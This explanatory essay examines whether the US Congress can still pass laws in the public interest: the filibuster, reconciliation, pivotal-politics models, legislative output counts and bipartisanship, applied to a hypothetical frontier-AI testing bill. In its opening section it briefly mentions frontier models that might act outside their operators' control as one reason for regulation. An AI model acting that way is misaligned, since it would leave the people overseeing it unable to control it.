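# Whether the US Political System Can Still Legislate in the Public Interest, and What That Means for Governing Advanced AI

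## What the question asks and how a federal law is made

Some observers think passing a federal law is no longer a realistic way to get something done soon, while others think Congress, the national legislature, works better than its reputation.

Dean Ball, whom the Hoover Institution identifies as the primary staff drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, is pessimistic. In *Clawed*, a March 2026 essay in Hyperdimensional, he called the notion of passing a law "increasingly a joke". The optimists include the political scientists Curry and Lee. In *Congress as Problem Solver* (2026), they count as much legislation from recent Congresses as from those of the 1980s, most of it passed with votes from both parties.

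The dispute matters for artificial intelligence because many plans for governing it begin with an act of Congress. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few companies that train such models are called frontier developers. Some people want the law to regulate frontier models because they expect the models to become capable of serious harm, such as by helping attackers break into computer systems or by acting outside their operators' control, and doubt that competing companies will restrain themselves. People who propose such laws usually assume three things, any of which could be wrong: that Congress can pass a good law, that federal agencies can carry it out, and that the government will not abuse its new powers.

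### From bill to law

Congress consists of a House of Representatives, whose 435 members serve two-year terms, and a Senate, where two senators from each of the 50 states serve six-year terms. Both chambers must agree to the same text before it goes to the president. Suppose a House member introduces a bill requiring frontier AI developers to test their models for dangerous abilities before release. *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, describes the usual steps for such a bill but notes that many bills skip or reorder them.

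The Speaker, who presides over the House, refers the bill to every committee with authority over part of its subject. A bill on AI testing might well go to several, with one taking the lead. Each committee receives far more bills than it can work on, so its chair, always a member of the majority party, decides which ones get attention, and many get none. If the chair takes an interest, the committee may hold a hearing, where agencies, companies and advocacy groups give their views, and then a markup, a meeting at which members propose and vote on changes to the text. A majority vote in committee sends the bill to the full House.

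Majority party leaders largely control what the House votes on. They bring up most bills under a fast procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no amendments but requires support from two thirds of those voting. For a contested bill, they turn to the Rules Committee, where their party outnumbers the minority nine to four. The committee writes the bill's terms of debate and usually limits amendments or rules them out. The House approves the terms, debates the bill and passes it by simple majority. A united majority party can complete these steps quickly.

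Senate leaders have no such tools. To take up the bill, the majority leader needs either the consent of every senator or a majority vote on a motion to proceed. Senators can debate that motion, the bill and each amendment without limit, and no Senate rule lets a simple majority end the debate. As a result, most bills need 60 of 100 votes to end debate and reach a final vote, a practice known as the filibuster. The vote to end debate is called a cloture vote. Sixteen senators sign a motion, the Senate votes on it two session days later, and if 60 agree, consideration is limited to 30 more hours. The Senate then votes on passage, which needs a simple majority. Opponents can force one cloture vote on the motion to proceed and then another on the bill.

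Senators have changed these thresholds before. According to the U.S. Senate's *About Filibusters and Cloture*, they had no formal way to end a debate until 1917, when they adopted a cloture rule that required two thirds of those voting. They lowered the threshold to 60 votes in 1975, and in the 2010s they let a simple majority end debate on nominations but kept the filibuster for legislation. According to Greene's *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (2026), a minority can now stop a bill just by voting against cloture, without anyone having to stand up and talk.

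If the Senate passes a different version from the House, the chambers trade amendments or appoint a conference committee, a temporary group of members from both, to write a compromise. Both chambers then vote on the compromise, which may require another cloture vote in the Senate. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign the bill or veto it. Two thirds of those voting in each chamber can override a veto, but they rarely do. If all of this doesn't happen within the two-year Congress in which the bill was introduced, a member has to reintroduce it in the next Congress and the process starts over.

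### Other routes, and who holds the votes

Reconciliation is a budget procedure that lets some tax and spending bills pass the Senate by simple majority. Bills on the federal debt limit also qualify, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reconciliation 4.0* (2026). The Budget Act caps debate on a reconciliation bill at 20 hours, so its supporters don't need to win a cloture vote. The Byrd rule, which the Congressional Research Service (2026) describes as surgical, limits what the bill can contain. A senator can object to any provision extraneous to the budget, and if the objection succeeds, only that provision is removed.

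Reconciliation would be an awkward fit for the imaginary testing bill. Money to hire government testers might survive an objection, but the bill's most important part, the duty on companies to test, probably would not, since it has little to do with the budget. Senator Elizabeth Warren made a similar distinction about her own party's program after the November 2026 elections. She argued that reconciliation could be used to pass some Democratic priorities, but treated a ban on stock trading by federal officials as a non-budget item that would have to pass another way, according to Anews' *As US Democrats look to next era, the veto and the filibuster* (2026).

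One such route is a must-pass bill, such as the annual defense authorization, which Congress nearly always enacts and to which members attach other measures. The Electoral Count Reform Act of 2022, which rewrote the rules for counting presidential electoral votes after Donald Trump tried to overturn the 2020 result, became law as part of a year-end spending package. Curry and Lee describe more than a year of Senate negotiation beforehand, and they say the measure could be attached to the spending bill because hardly anyone still objected to it. So a must-pass bill saves floor time and gives a measure a target date for passage, but it is a poor way to pass something that one party's leaders strongly oppose. Must-pass bills can also be late. CBS News' *Schumer elected Senate majority leader, defeating progressive challenge from Van Hollen* mentions two record-breaking government shutdowns in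 the Congress now ending.

How useful each route is depends on who holds the presidency. Under unified government, one party controls the White House and both chambers. Under divided government, the other party holds at least one chamber. If it holds both, it can pass a reconciliation bill alone, but the president can veto it. Divided government returns in January 2027, when Democrats take over the House and Senate for the last two years of Trump's term. They will have 56 Senate seats by Greene's count. An ordinary bill will need at least four Republican votes to get past a filibuster, and overriding a veto with every senator voting would take at least eleven Republican senators. Bargaining remains possible. In remarks that WPXI's *The Latest* carried on December 1, Trump pointed to his veto but also claimed that both sides want to make deals.

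### Three tests of the public interest

A bill can pass all of these votes and still be a bad law. People who ask whether Congress legislates in the public interest may be asking whether it follows a fair process, whether its laws agree with what citizens want, or whether the laws do any good. A law can easily meet one of these standards and fail another. For example, an unpopular law that one party forces through may still do good.

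Curry and Lee separate procedural criteria from outcome criteria. The procedural question is whether lawmakers make serious, good-faith efforts to address public problems. Curry and Lee judge this by whether Congress reflects the country's political diversity and builds broad support for what it enacts. The outcome question is whether those efforts succeed. Responsiveness, the degree to which policy changes follow what citizens say they want, doesn't fit very well under either heading.

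Most people care about results, which are the hardest of the three to judge. The problems are complex, and it may take decades to learn whether a policy has worked. Curry and Lee give the example of climate policy, where nobody can yet know whether a given approach will work. People also disagree about what would count as success. Even if they agreed on that for each issue, somebody would have to choose which issues to grade and decide how much a success on one makes up for a failure on another. An AI safety law meant to prevent a rare disaster would add another difficulty, because we would expect years without a disaster under a good law, and quite possibly under a pointless one too.

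For these reasons Curry and Lee judge Congress mainly on procedure, which they acknowledge is the easier test. This seems a fair starting point, but relying on it alone is risky. Whether Congress followed a fair process on the bills it passed is little help in judging its neglect of other problems, and they grant that it never took up many of them.

### Gridlock, capture and backsliding

Complaints about a broken political system often run together failures that have different causes.

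Gridlock is the failure to change policy on a recognized problem because no proposal can clear every required vote. An example would be 44 senators blocking the testing requirement for frontier models when the other 56 supported it.

Capture occurs when an industry controls the lawmaking or regulation meant to govern it. In this case Congress does pass a law, but the law serves the few. An example would be a licensing scheme that the largest frontier developers helped write and that no smaller rival can afford to comply with.

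Democratic backsliding is a gradual weakening of fair elections, civil liberties and checks on power, led by elected officials. As it proceeds, the law constrains those in power less, whatever statutes are in force. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop contractual limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Critics see this as a case of backsliding involving AI, and Rosen (2026), writing for the University of Oxford, calls the step unprecedented against an American company. One such decision is not backsliding, which is a pattern over years, but it is the sort of act that makes up the pattern.

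It is important to keep these problems apart because a remedy for one can worsen another. Ending the filibuster would ease gridlock, but it would do nothing about capture, and it would make it easier for a majority to give a president of its own party more power. Leaving gridlock alone, however, may encourage executive overreach. The Miller Center's *Congressional Dysfunction*, a research page from a center that studies the presidency, groups several essays under that claim, and Ball's essay contains the same argument, that officials who give up on legislation turn to whatever powers they already have. The link is plausible, though a president with a cooperative Congress may overreach as well.

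### What a law on advanced AI would need

An adequate law for frontier AI models would need technical expertise, speed, binding force, durability and limits on the government's own use of AI. Many other laws need some of these, but AI is hard to legislate for because it needs all of them together.

Expertise comes first because someone has to define which models the law covers and what counts as an adequate test. In Congress, that expertise is mostly found in the standing committees, whose members often serve for many years and learn a subject well, but few of them have worked on AI for long. Congress would probably set the law's aims and leave the details to an agency, which would then need the expertise itself.

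Speed matters because AI models change within months, while a Congress lasts two years. The electoral count reform took more than a year of talks, even though both parties accepted that the old law was faulty. Congress can move faster in an emergency. On March 19, 2020, the Senate's Republican leader published a $1 trillion plan for pandemic relief, and by the end of the month Congress had enacted a $2.2 trillion version, the CARES Act. But most advocates of AI regulation don't want the law written during an emergency.

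They use "binding force" to mean a duty that a company or an official cannot drop when it becomes inconvenient. Voluntary commitments lack it, and contracts have less of it than one might think. For example, the Trump administration accepted Anthropic's limits on military use in 2025 but then, Ball recounts, changed its mind and threatened the company.

Passing a law quickly can make it less durable. Reconciliation lets a majority party get past a Senate minority quickly, but a law that one party passes alone gives the other party a strong reason to undo it. Democrats used reconciliation to create a set of clean-energy tax credits in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. Three years later, Republicans used the same procedure to dismantle or phase out many of them. By then, Curry and Lee point out, businesses and consumers had committed billions of dollars in reliance on the credits. In an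 AI law, a testing duty should outlast an election, but technical thresholds should be open to updating because they will otherwise soon cover the wrong models.

Limits on the government's own use of AI are the easiest part to leave out of a plan for regulating AI companies. The government buys these systems as well as regulating them, and it could use them to watch its citizens on a scale that once required a very large staff. Ball thinks private firms should probably not set such limits by contract, but regards legal limits as "of paramount importance". Legal limits may also be the hardest part to enact, because they would restrain the president's own agencies and the president can veto them.

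## How a bill with majority support can still fail

Congress can fail to pass a law that most of its members want, even when all of them act in good faith. In *Institutional and Partisan Sources of Gridlock*, Krehbiel (1996) traced this to rules that require more than a simple majority. He argued that a bill's fate depends on its pivots, the legislators whose votes decide whether it gets past a filibuster or a veto. Gridlock is therefore normal even under unified government, he concluded, though many people at the time blamed divided government. He developed the argument in a 1998 book, *Pivotal Politics*.

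### Legislators on a line

In the pivotal politics model, each legislator's preferred policy on a single issue is a point on a line from most liberal to most conservative. The existing policy is also a point on that line, and legislators vote for a bill only if it would move policy closer to the point they prefer. If a simple majority were enough to pass a bill, policy would settle near the median legislator, who has as many colleagues on the left as on the right.

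The filibuster lets 41 senators block a bill that the other 59 support. Brady and Volden (1998) point out in *Revolving Gridlock* that if we number the senators from left to right, the 41st senator and the 40 further left can stop a majority from moving policy to the right by voting against cloture. The same is true of the 60th senator and the 40 further right when a majority tries to move policy to the left. So if the existing policy lies between the positions of the 41st and 60th senators, nobody can change it.

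A conservative president widens this interval on the right. He can veto a bill that moves policy left, and its supporters then need 67 senators instead of 60, so the interval runs from the 41st senator to the 67th. Under a liberal president it runs from the 34th to the 60th. A moderate president widens it less, because he will sign some bills that the 67th senator would oppose. The House has no filibuster, so under a conservative president its interval runs only from the median member to the 290th from the left, whose vote completes a two-thirds majority. Congress can change only policies that lie outside both chambers' intervals.

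Even then, the pivot limits how far policy moves. In 1989 the federal minimum wage was $3.35 an hour, and Brady and Volden put the veto pivot's preferred wage at $4.00. Since $3.35 was 65 cents below that, the pivot would have preferred any higher wage under $4.65. Congress passed $4.55. President George H. W. Bush, who had offered $4.25, vetoed the bill, enough legislators voted to sustain the veto, and the Democrats settled for $4.25. That wage fell within the model's range, but the model doesn't predict where in the range a bargain will end. Taken literally, it also implies that the pivot should have accepted $4.55 over $3.35. The veto probably held because legislators expected a smaller raise to follow.

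The model also helps explain why must-pass bills are so useful. When an ordinary bill fails, the existing policy continues, but when a spending bill fails, the money stops, which hardly anyone wants. Ryan and Minkoff find that a wider gridlock interval leads Congress to put more substantive policy into spending bills. Even so, Senate Democrats refused in early 2026 to fund immigration enforcement without reforms, and the Department of Homeland Security was still shut down two months later, according to KIOS's *Under pressure from President Trump, can the filibuster survive 2026?* (2026).

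### The numbers for January 2027

Besides their 56 Senate seats, Democrats have won 260 of the 435 House seats, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*, and Republicans are the favorites in the two Louisiana runoffs still to come on December 12. Suppose that every Democrat supports a bill requiring frontier developers to test their models, and that every member votes. The bill then needs these Republican votes:

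| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 260 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Pass the Senate | 51 | 56 | 0 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

If all the Democrats stand to the left of all the Republicans, the 41st senator is a fairly moderate Democrat and the 67th is the eleventh most moderate Republican. Congress can't change any existing policy that falls between their positions. The testing bill could have the support of the whole House and 66 senators and still fail if Trump vetoed it.

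Finding even four Republican senators may be hard. The New Republic's *Why I'm Nervous as Hell That the Democrats Are Going to Screw This Up* argues that three might vote with Democrats on a given bill, but that the fourth, whose vote would decide the outcome, would face a well-financed primary challenger. It adds that Democrats may need a fifth because they can't rely on their own Senator John Fetterman. The essay is about Democratic priorities such as health insurance subsidies, though, and a Republican would probably risk less by supporting an AI bill that had Republican sponsors from the start.

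Democrats could remove the 60-vote hurdle by changing Senate practice on a party-line vote, and their leader, Chuck Schumer, said on December 1 that they would discuss it. RedState's *DOJ Veteran Calls Schumer's Bluff on Ending the Filibuster* (2026) quotes Bill Shipley, a Justice Department veteran, who expects them to keep the filibuster because they would still be short of the 67 votes needed to override a veto. The model supports Shipley's reasoning for any bill that Trump is determined to veto. Ending the filibuster would help Democrats only with a bill that Trump would sign but 41 senators would block.

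Common Dreams' *After Blue Tsunami, It's Time for Democrats to Destroy the Senate Filibuster* argues that ending the filibuster would force Trump to sign popular bills or take the blame for vetoing them. That could change what legislators want after the next election, but it wouldn't get an AI law passed in 2027.

### When the world changes and the law does not

Although nobody can change a policy inside the interval, Congress doesn't run out of things to do, partly because elections move the interval and partly because the same law can have different effects as the world changes. Political scientists call the second cause policy drift. *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World* (Callander and Krehbiel, 2012) models it by treating the outcome as the sum of the policy and the state of the world, so the outcome can shift even if nobody touches the law. One of its examples is a tax rule on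 "carried interest", which originally encouraged real estate investment but now lets private equity managers pay a lower rate on their fees.

Drift within the interval changes a policy's effects without a new law. Inflation cut the minimum wage's purchasing power by about a quarter in the 1980s. Liberals wanted to restore it, but conservatives preferred the lower real wage and could block an increase. In September 1988, 53 senators voted to end a filibuster against an increase, seven fewer than the 60 required. Congress raised the wage only after it had fallen too low for the pivots as well.

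The same could happen with AI. Suppose we rate how loosely the law controls frontier models in practice, from 0 for the tightest control to 10 for none. The median senator wants 4, the 67th wants 7, and existing law produces 6. The 67th senator would oppose tighter control, so a veto would hold. Then the models become much more capable. The statute stays the same, but it misses the new dangers and now produces an 8. That is one point from the 67th senator's ideal, so he or she would accept any law that produced between 6 and 8, and Congress could override a veto to bring control back to 6. Further drift would allow a larger correction. If the old law had drifted to 10, the 67th senator would have accepted a 4, which is the median senator's ideal.

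This is encouraging only if legislators notice the change and most of them dislike it. *Dynamic Policymaking with Decay* (Callander and Martin, 2016) distinguishes drift, which helps one side at the other's expense, from decay, which leaves everyone worse off. Inflation caused drift in the minimum wage because employers gained what workers lost. The spread of the automobile caused decay in traffic law, since nobody wanted cars to kill thousands of children. The paper shows that decay can break gridlock even when the old policy lies at the center of the interval, because all sides gain from a repair. AI will probably cause both drift and decay. Nearly every legislator will want a remedy if AI models help criminals break into hospital computers, but some will be content to leave the law alone if AI moves income from workers to company owners.

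Two other results matter for AI. Whoever controls the agenda can use the shared need for a repair to win concessions on matters that divide the parties. The new traffic laws, for instance, favored drivers over pedestrians. If some policymakers learn of the decay before others, they may reject each other's deals and let the damage build up. In this version of the model, policymakers respond quickly to sudden crises but let slow ones worsen. AI developers often see a problem first, and Congress may learn of it late.

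Callander and Krehbiel show that legislators who can't agree on a new rule may still agree to let an agency adjust the rule as circumstances change. Neither side knows how those changes will affect outcomes, and both dislike large swings. They can't rely on a promise to update the law later, because whichever side gained from the changes would break it. An agency can make the adjustment, and the supermajority rules then protect it from interference by Congress. But both sides must find the agency acceptable. In one numerical example, the pivots are at 0 and 2 and the existing policy is at 1.5, and the pivots delegate only if the agency's own preference lies between about 1.39 and 1.54. This suggests that Congress is more likely to give an AI regulator broad powers if neither party expects the regulator to move policy far.

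### Whether gridlock protects the public

Some people regard gridlock as a safeguard and think a Congress that struggles to act is working much as the framers intended. James Madison argued in the *Federalist Papers*, essays written to win support for the Constitution, that a second chamber would protect citizens because anyone with a corrupt scheme would need the consent of two different bodies. He also thought American legislatures passed too many laws and changed them too often. Zaino (2025), in *At 250, A System Conceived for Deadlock and Inaction*, explains that the framers had lived under a king they considered a tyrant and divided power to protect liberty.

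Recent fights over election law give this defense some support. In January 2022 Democrats came within two votes of weakening the filibuster to pass a federal voting bill. In 2026 Trump pressed Republicans to end it to pass the SAVE America Act, which would require voter identification and proof of citizenship, but they declined. Each party thought the other's bill would tilt elections, and the filibuster stopped both. Another benefit, according to Brady and Volden, is that members of Congress don't spend all their time chasing small shifts in public opinion.

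Madison's arguments don't support the filibuster, however. In *Federalist* No. 58, he considered requiring more than a majority to pass laws. He granted that this would obstruct some hasty measures but rejected it because it would transfer power to the minority. The Constitution reserves supermajorities for a few matters, such as treaties and veto overrides. If the Senate ended the filibuster, a bill would still face the Constitution's own obstacles, which are passage by both chambers and the president's veto.

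A broader reply is that gridlock "is not neutral," as an essay in The American Prospect puts it, because old policies work differently as the economy changes. This objection is strong in the case of AI. If Congress passes nothing, it avoids a hasty law, but companies continue to decide for themselves which models are safe enough to release. Gridlock also doesn't reliably restrain the government, since it protects the powers a president already has.

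Gridlock is a better safeguard when the existing situation is tolerable and a bad law would be hard to reverse. People who expect AI to change little in the next decade can reasonably prefer to wait, but those who expect it to cause serious harm within a few years have much less reason to.

### What the line leaves out

The model is less successful at predicting how many laws Congress passes. Under the model, a wider gridlock interval should mean fewer important laws, but researchers have found only weak support for this. Gray and Jenkins (2017), in *Pivotal Politics and the ideological content of Landmark Laws*, found the expected pattern once they separated major laws that raised ideological disputes from those that did not. The model is therefore a better guide to fights between left and right than to Congress's other work, and much of AI policy doesn't yet divide legislators that way.

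The political scientist George Tsebelis calls anyone whose agreement is needed to change policy a veto player. Policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows and their views move further apart, though a player whose views lie between those of the others adds no new obstacle. This approach is more general than Krehbiel's line because it can cover several issues at once and include people the line leaves out.

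Party leaders are the most important of these. Suppose all 175 Republicans in the new House and 50 Democrats favor an AI bill that the other 210 Democrats oppose. The bill has majority support, with 225 votes, but the Democratic leaders can decline to schedule it. In the Senate, too, the majority largely controls which measures reach the floor. A minority can respond by blocking other business until its demands are met. According to LegBranch's *How filibustering and strategic parties contribute to gridlock*, Senate Democrats did this repeatedly in the late 1990s to bring up campaign finance reform. In 1988 the Republican leader Bob Dole tied the filibuster of the minimum wage bill to a demand for action on Ronald Reagan's judicial nominees.

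Committee chairs defend their authority even against members of their own party. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker, had not ruled out a select panel on AI, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their jurisdictions. A select panel could build expertise and spare a bill from passing through several committees, but each chair would lose influence over a subject that voters care about.

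Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, is hard to place on the line. Lawmakers of both parties resisted Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, as Victoria Flick reported in the newsletter that carried Zaino's essay. A Republican may dislike regulation but want states to keep their powers, while a Democrat may accept preemption if the federal rules are strict enough. So the senator who supplies the 60th vote for a testing requirement may vote against the same requirement if it comes with preemption. Preemption can also strain a coalition. Lau and colleagues describe a House Democrat who was rewriting a bipartisan AI bill so that it would override only weaker state laws, and whose Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

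Curry and Lee think the line itself is misleading because it treats any gain for the left as a loss for the right. In real negotiations, they argue, lawmakers often agree that a problem exists and then add or drop issues until both parties prefer the bill to doing nothing. In the CARES Act, they added issues, and the final law covered both parties' priorities. Republicans wanted aid for businesses, cash payments, loans to industries and support for health care. Democrats wanted an extra $600 a week for the unemployed, a pause on student loan payments and more money for hospitals and states.

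Nine months later the parties did the reverse, dropping the two demands that divided them and passing about $900 billion of further relief they agreed on. Democrats had wanted aid to state governments, and Republicans had wanted protection from pandemic lawsuits. Senators also kept the electoral count reform narrow by leaving out voting rights and campaign finance, although they still had to overcome a dispute with a House committee that thought it should lead.

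These cases show that the model can be too pessimistic, but Curry and Lee chose them as examples of success, and they know of no research on how Congress negotiates the scope of a law. So we can't use their account to predict which bargains will work. Negotiators could widen an AI bill by trading a testing duty for preemption, or narrow it by leaving preemption out and passing only what both parties accept. Narrowing the bill is easier if it can do without the disputed part. If the parties disagree about whether to bind frontier developers at all, a bill that leaves out that question could pass easily but regulate almost nothing.

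## How much Congress enacts, and with whose votes

A few selected successes don't show how often Congress acts, so researchers also count the laws it passes. The current two-year Congress, the 119th, passed 121 laws before the November elections, the second-lowest total at that stage in 40 years (DeSilver, 2026, *The 119th Congress Is Among the Least Productive*).

DeSilver, who writes for the Pew Research Center, reviewed every public law from the last 20 Congresses and compared the Congresses at the same stage of their two-year terms. For the current Congress, that was October 14, according to Fingerlakes1's *Congress has passed second-fewest laws in four decades at this point* (2026). He excluded private laws, which benefit particular people, and separated ceremonial laws, such as those that rename federal buildings or authorize commemorative coins, from substantive ones.

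| Congress | Laws before the election | Substantive laws |
|---|---|---|
| 100th to 110th (1987–2008), average | 440 | 306 |
| 118th (2023–24) | 106 | 84 |
| 119th (2025–26) | 121 | 109 |

Congress passes fewer laws than it did in the 1990s, but the totals exaggerate the decline. By the same point in their terms, the older Congresses had passed an average of 134 ceremonial laws and the current one had passed 12, which accounts for more than a third of the difference in totals. On the other hand, about a fifth of the current Congress's laws only overturn an earlier rule.

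The total has grown since October to at least 154. The National Archives' *Public Laws*, the official list, had reached 138 by November 3, and the White House announced 16 more signings over the following month. The new laws, each counted equally, range from a change in Social Security terminology (White House, *Congressional Bills H.R. 5284, H.R. 8352, and H.R. 10159 Signed into Law*, 2026) to an overhaul of federal permits for energy projects (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law*, 2026).

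Congress normally passes many of its laws late in its term. The 118th Congress ended with 274 laws, according to the National Archives' *Previous Sessions of Congress Public Law Numbers*, so it enacted 168 of them after the point DeSilver used for comparison. The current Congress would need about 120 more by January 3 to match that total, and it has roughly three weeks of work left, according to the National Law Review's *Beltway Buzz, December 4, 2026* (2026). Even 274 would be well short of the 362 laws enacted by the 117th Congress (2021–2022).

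### Fewer laws, but longer ones

Curry and Lee accept that Congress passes fewer laws than it did in the middle of the 20th century, but they argue that it now puts more into each one. They measure output in pages and find no decline. The Congresses of 2019–20 and 2021–22 both set records for the amount of law enacted, the first under divided government and the second under unified government.

The page counts come from a long-running series by the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organization. According to Brookings (2024), the Congress of 1947–48 passed 906 public laws averaging 2.5 pages, and the Congress of 1973–74 passed 649 averaging 5.3 pages. The first 138 laws of the current Congress average more than 22 pages.

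Laws have grown because Congress increasingly uses omnibus bills, which bundle many measures into one. The bill-tracking site GovTrack tried to count these measures separately in *Congress's productive 2025 (And don't let anyone tell you otherwise)* (2025), an essay republished by The Fulcrum. It found that Trump signed only 61 laws that year, but they enacted 196 bills. The annual defense act alone incorporated 40 other bills.

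Curry and Lee's page counts stop in 2024, before the current Congress began. The National Archives' *119th Congress* lists 2,008 pages of laws for the first session and 1,103 for the second as of November 3. The total of 3,111 pages is about 90% of the 1973–74 total, from about a fifth as many laws. Another defense act as long as the last one would take the current Congress well past the 1973–74 total. By this measure, it has enacted a lot, but probably less than its recent predecessors had at this point. GovTrack compared the pages Trump signed in 2025 with the totals at the same point in seven earlier presidential terms, and five of those were higher, including the one from his own first term.

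Page counts are a poor guide to importance, though. The defense act and the 2025 reconciliation law fill nearly four fifths of the first session's pages. The Rescissions Act, which cut money for foreign aid and public broadcasting, takes up four pages.

### Who votes for these laws

Curry and Lee's more important claim is that both parties usually support what Congress enacts. Over the past 50 years, the average law passed the Senate with 77 votes and the House with 78% support. Uncontroversial minor laws could inflate those figures, so Curry and Lee also looked at the laws the political scientist David Mayhew lists as important. These averaged 77% support in the Senate and 70% in the House. In a typical Congress, every important law wins the votes of at least 10% of the minority party.

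This is good evidence that most laws are bipartisan but weak evidence that Congress is good at reaching agreement, because the averages cover only bills that passed. A filibuster usually blocks a bill with 55 supporters in the Senate, so that bill never lowers the average. A Congress that passed one law a year with 90 votes and failed at everything else would have a very high average.

To see how often Congress fails, we need a list of what it was trying to do. Curry and Lee compiled one for 1985 to 2024 from the opening speeches of every Speaker and Senate majority leader, and from the low bill numbers that party leaders reserve for their priorities, such as H.R. 1 to H.R. 10 in the House. Only 152 of the 312 priorities they found, or about half, became law.

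They also recorded how the majority party got each success:

- In 54% of cases, it began with a partisan proposal and then backed down on the parts that the minority opposed.
- In 33%, it sought broad support from the start.
- In 8%, it traded, pairing its own priorities with some of the minority's.
- In 14%, it passed the law over the minority's opposition without significant concessions, which Curry and Lee call a steamroll.

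The figures add up to more than 100% because some laws took more than one route. Steamrolls produced about 21 laws in 40 years, or 7% of everything majority parties set out to do.

The failure rate could make Congress look either less or more capable than it is. Party leaders put some bills on their lists to make a point, without expecting them to pass, and those failures are weak evidence about Congress's abilities. But a party that proposes a sweeping reform and settles for a modest one counts as having succeeded. If the pattern holds, a party that made AI testing one of its 16 or so priorities would have roughly even odds of passing something on it, and would probably have to drop whatever the other party disliked most.

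The current Congress fits this bipartisan pattern less well. By the National Archives' list, 24 of the 72 laws from its first session passed under procedures that don't allow a filibuster. They were the reconciliation law, the Rescissions Act and 22 resolutions overturning agency rules. The Congressional Review Act lets the Senate pass such resolutions by simple majority, so none of the 22 needed Democratic votes, though some may have won them. In Trump's first term, Republicans used 14 of these resolutions against Obama-era rules.

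The permitting law, which Trump signed on December 3, needed Democratic votes to pass. It speeds up environmental reviews and limits lawsuits against energy and infrastructure projects. The Associated Press' *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects* describes it as a rare case in which Trump worked with Democrats. *Trump Signs Permit Bill, Pledges New Era For Construction* (Mehta, 2026) reports that the House passed it by 249 votes to 176. The National Law Review counts 46 Democrats among the 249, and the bill would have failed if they had voted no.

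Curry and Lee's 10% test is a low bar. The law passes it easily, even though most Democrats in both chambers did not vote for it and one of their leaders on environmental policy called it a major rollback of protections.

### Dividing by the problems

The political scientist Sarah Binder measures gridlock as the share of issues facing Congress that remain unresolved. In *Polarized We Govern?*, Binder (2014) identified these issues from the unsigned editorials of the *New York Times*. According to Brookings' *3 Charts that Capture the Rise in Congressional Gridlock*, she listed every issue the editorials raised for Congress, whether or not the newspaper favored action. She then used news coverage and congressional documents to determine whether Congress and the president had acted on each one.

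Binder's Brookings paper *Polarized We Govern* found that gridlock had risen steadily over half a century. Its latest gridlock score was 75% for issues that were the subject of at least four editorials. The data end in 2012, so we can't use them to judge whether the record-setting Congresses of 2019 to 2022 did any better.

Binder's findings and those of Curry and Lee can both be right. If one Congress resolves ten of 20 issues and a later one resolves ten of 40, both may enact the same number of pages of law, but the gridlock score rises from 50% to 75%. AI could likewise stay on the agenda unresolved for a decade without affecting the page count.

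The two lists of issues also differ. Curry and Lee's contains what the majority party wanted to do, while Binder's contains what newspaper editors thought was important, including problems the majority preferred to ignore. We would expect Congress to do worse on hers. Binder's approach is better for judging neglect, which Curry and Lee's misses, but it depends heavily on the judgment of one newspaper's editors. It also counts an issue as unresolved even if most people would rather leave the law alone.

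Anyone building such a score must also decide what counts as action. In a later review article, Binder (2015) argued that Congress's ability to solve problems seemed to have reached new lows even when it and the president agreed on big issues. If so, a gridlock score may overstate how well Congress performs, because a weak deal can count as resolving an issue. Counts of laws and pages have the same weakness.

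### Oversight

None of these measures covers Congress's other work, such as checking how the executive branch uses its powers. Ornstein (2026) considered that work too in *Report Card for the 119th Congress*, and judged Congress much more harshly. Ornstein, a political scientist long at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research organization, gave the current Congress a D-minus for legislation and judged that it had failed at oversight, investigations, vetting nominees, defending its own powers and policing its members' ethics. He called this Congress "perhaps the worst I have seen in well over five decades".

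His grade for legislation depends partly on his dislike of the 2025 reconciliation law's contents, so a supporter of that law would grade differently. His complaint about oversight is harder to dismiss. He says Congress failed to investigate many subjects, including the destruction of the foreign aid agency USAID, the war with Iran and insider trading by officials. GovTrack, which defended Congress's output in 2025, made similar criticisms. It noted that Congress had stayed silent on Trump's tariffs, although the Constitution gives Congress the power to impose them, and had let him fire inspectors general, the officials who look for abuses inside agencies.

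The Los Angeles Times' *A historically paralyzed Congress faces its voters* (2026) reports that this Congress has passed fewer bills than any predecessor in modern times, and quotes another scholar, Charles Stewart of MIT, who expects it to rank among the most ineffective in history. But in DeSilver's count, the 118th Congress had passed fewer bills by the same stage. The public seems to agree with the critics, since only 10% of Americans approve of Congress's performance.

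There have been exceptions. House members used a rarely invoked rule to force a vote on the Epstein Files Transparency Act against the Speaker's wishes. The act, which orders the administration to release its files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, became law despite Trump's opposition, but Ornstein says Trump then refused to follow it. Weak oversight is a serious problem for anyone who wants to give the government new powers over AI, because legal limits on those powers do little if Congress doesn't check whether officials respect them. Democrats will have a stronger motive to check when they take over the committees in January.

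### Why some laws last

A law's value also depends on how long it lasts. Curry and Lee contrast the Electoral Count Reform Act of 2022 with the clean-energy tax credits that Democrats enacted the same year. Both parties wanted to replace the vague 1887 law on counting electoral votes, but their members disagreed about whether state or federal courts should hear disputes and how much power governors should have.

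In the summer of 2022, a group of 16 senators led by the Democrat Joe Manchin and the Republican Susan Collins published a draft bill. The bill made clear that the vice president has only a ceremonial role in counting electoral votes. It required governors to certify their states' electors, subject to fast review in federal court. It also required a fifth of each chamber to support an objection before Congress would vote on it.

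House Democrats wrote a more complex bill, which allowed more kinds of challenge to a state's electors but raised the threshold for objections in Congress to a third. Only ten House Republicans voted for it. The final law kept the Senate bill's structure and made changes to reassure Democrats, such as emphasizing that legal challenges should rest mainly on state law. The liberal Center for American Progress and the libertarian Cato Institute praised it.

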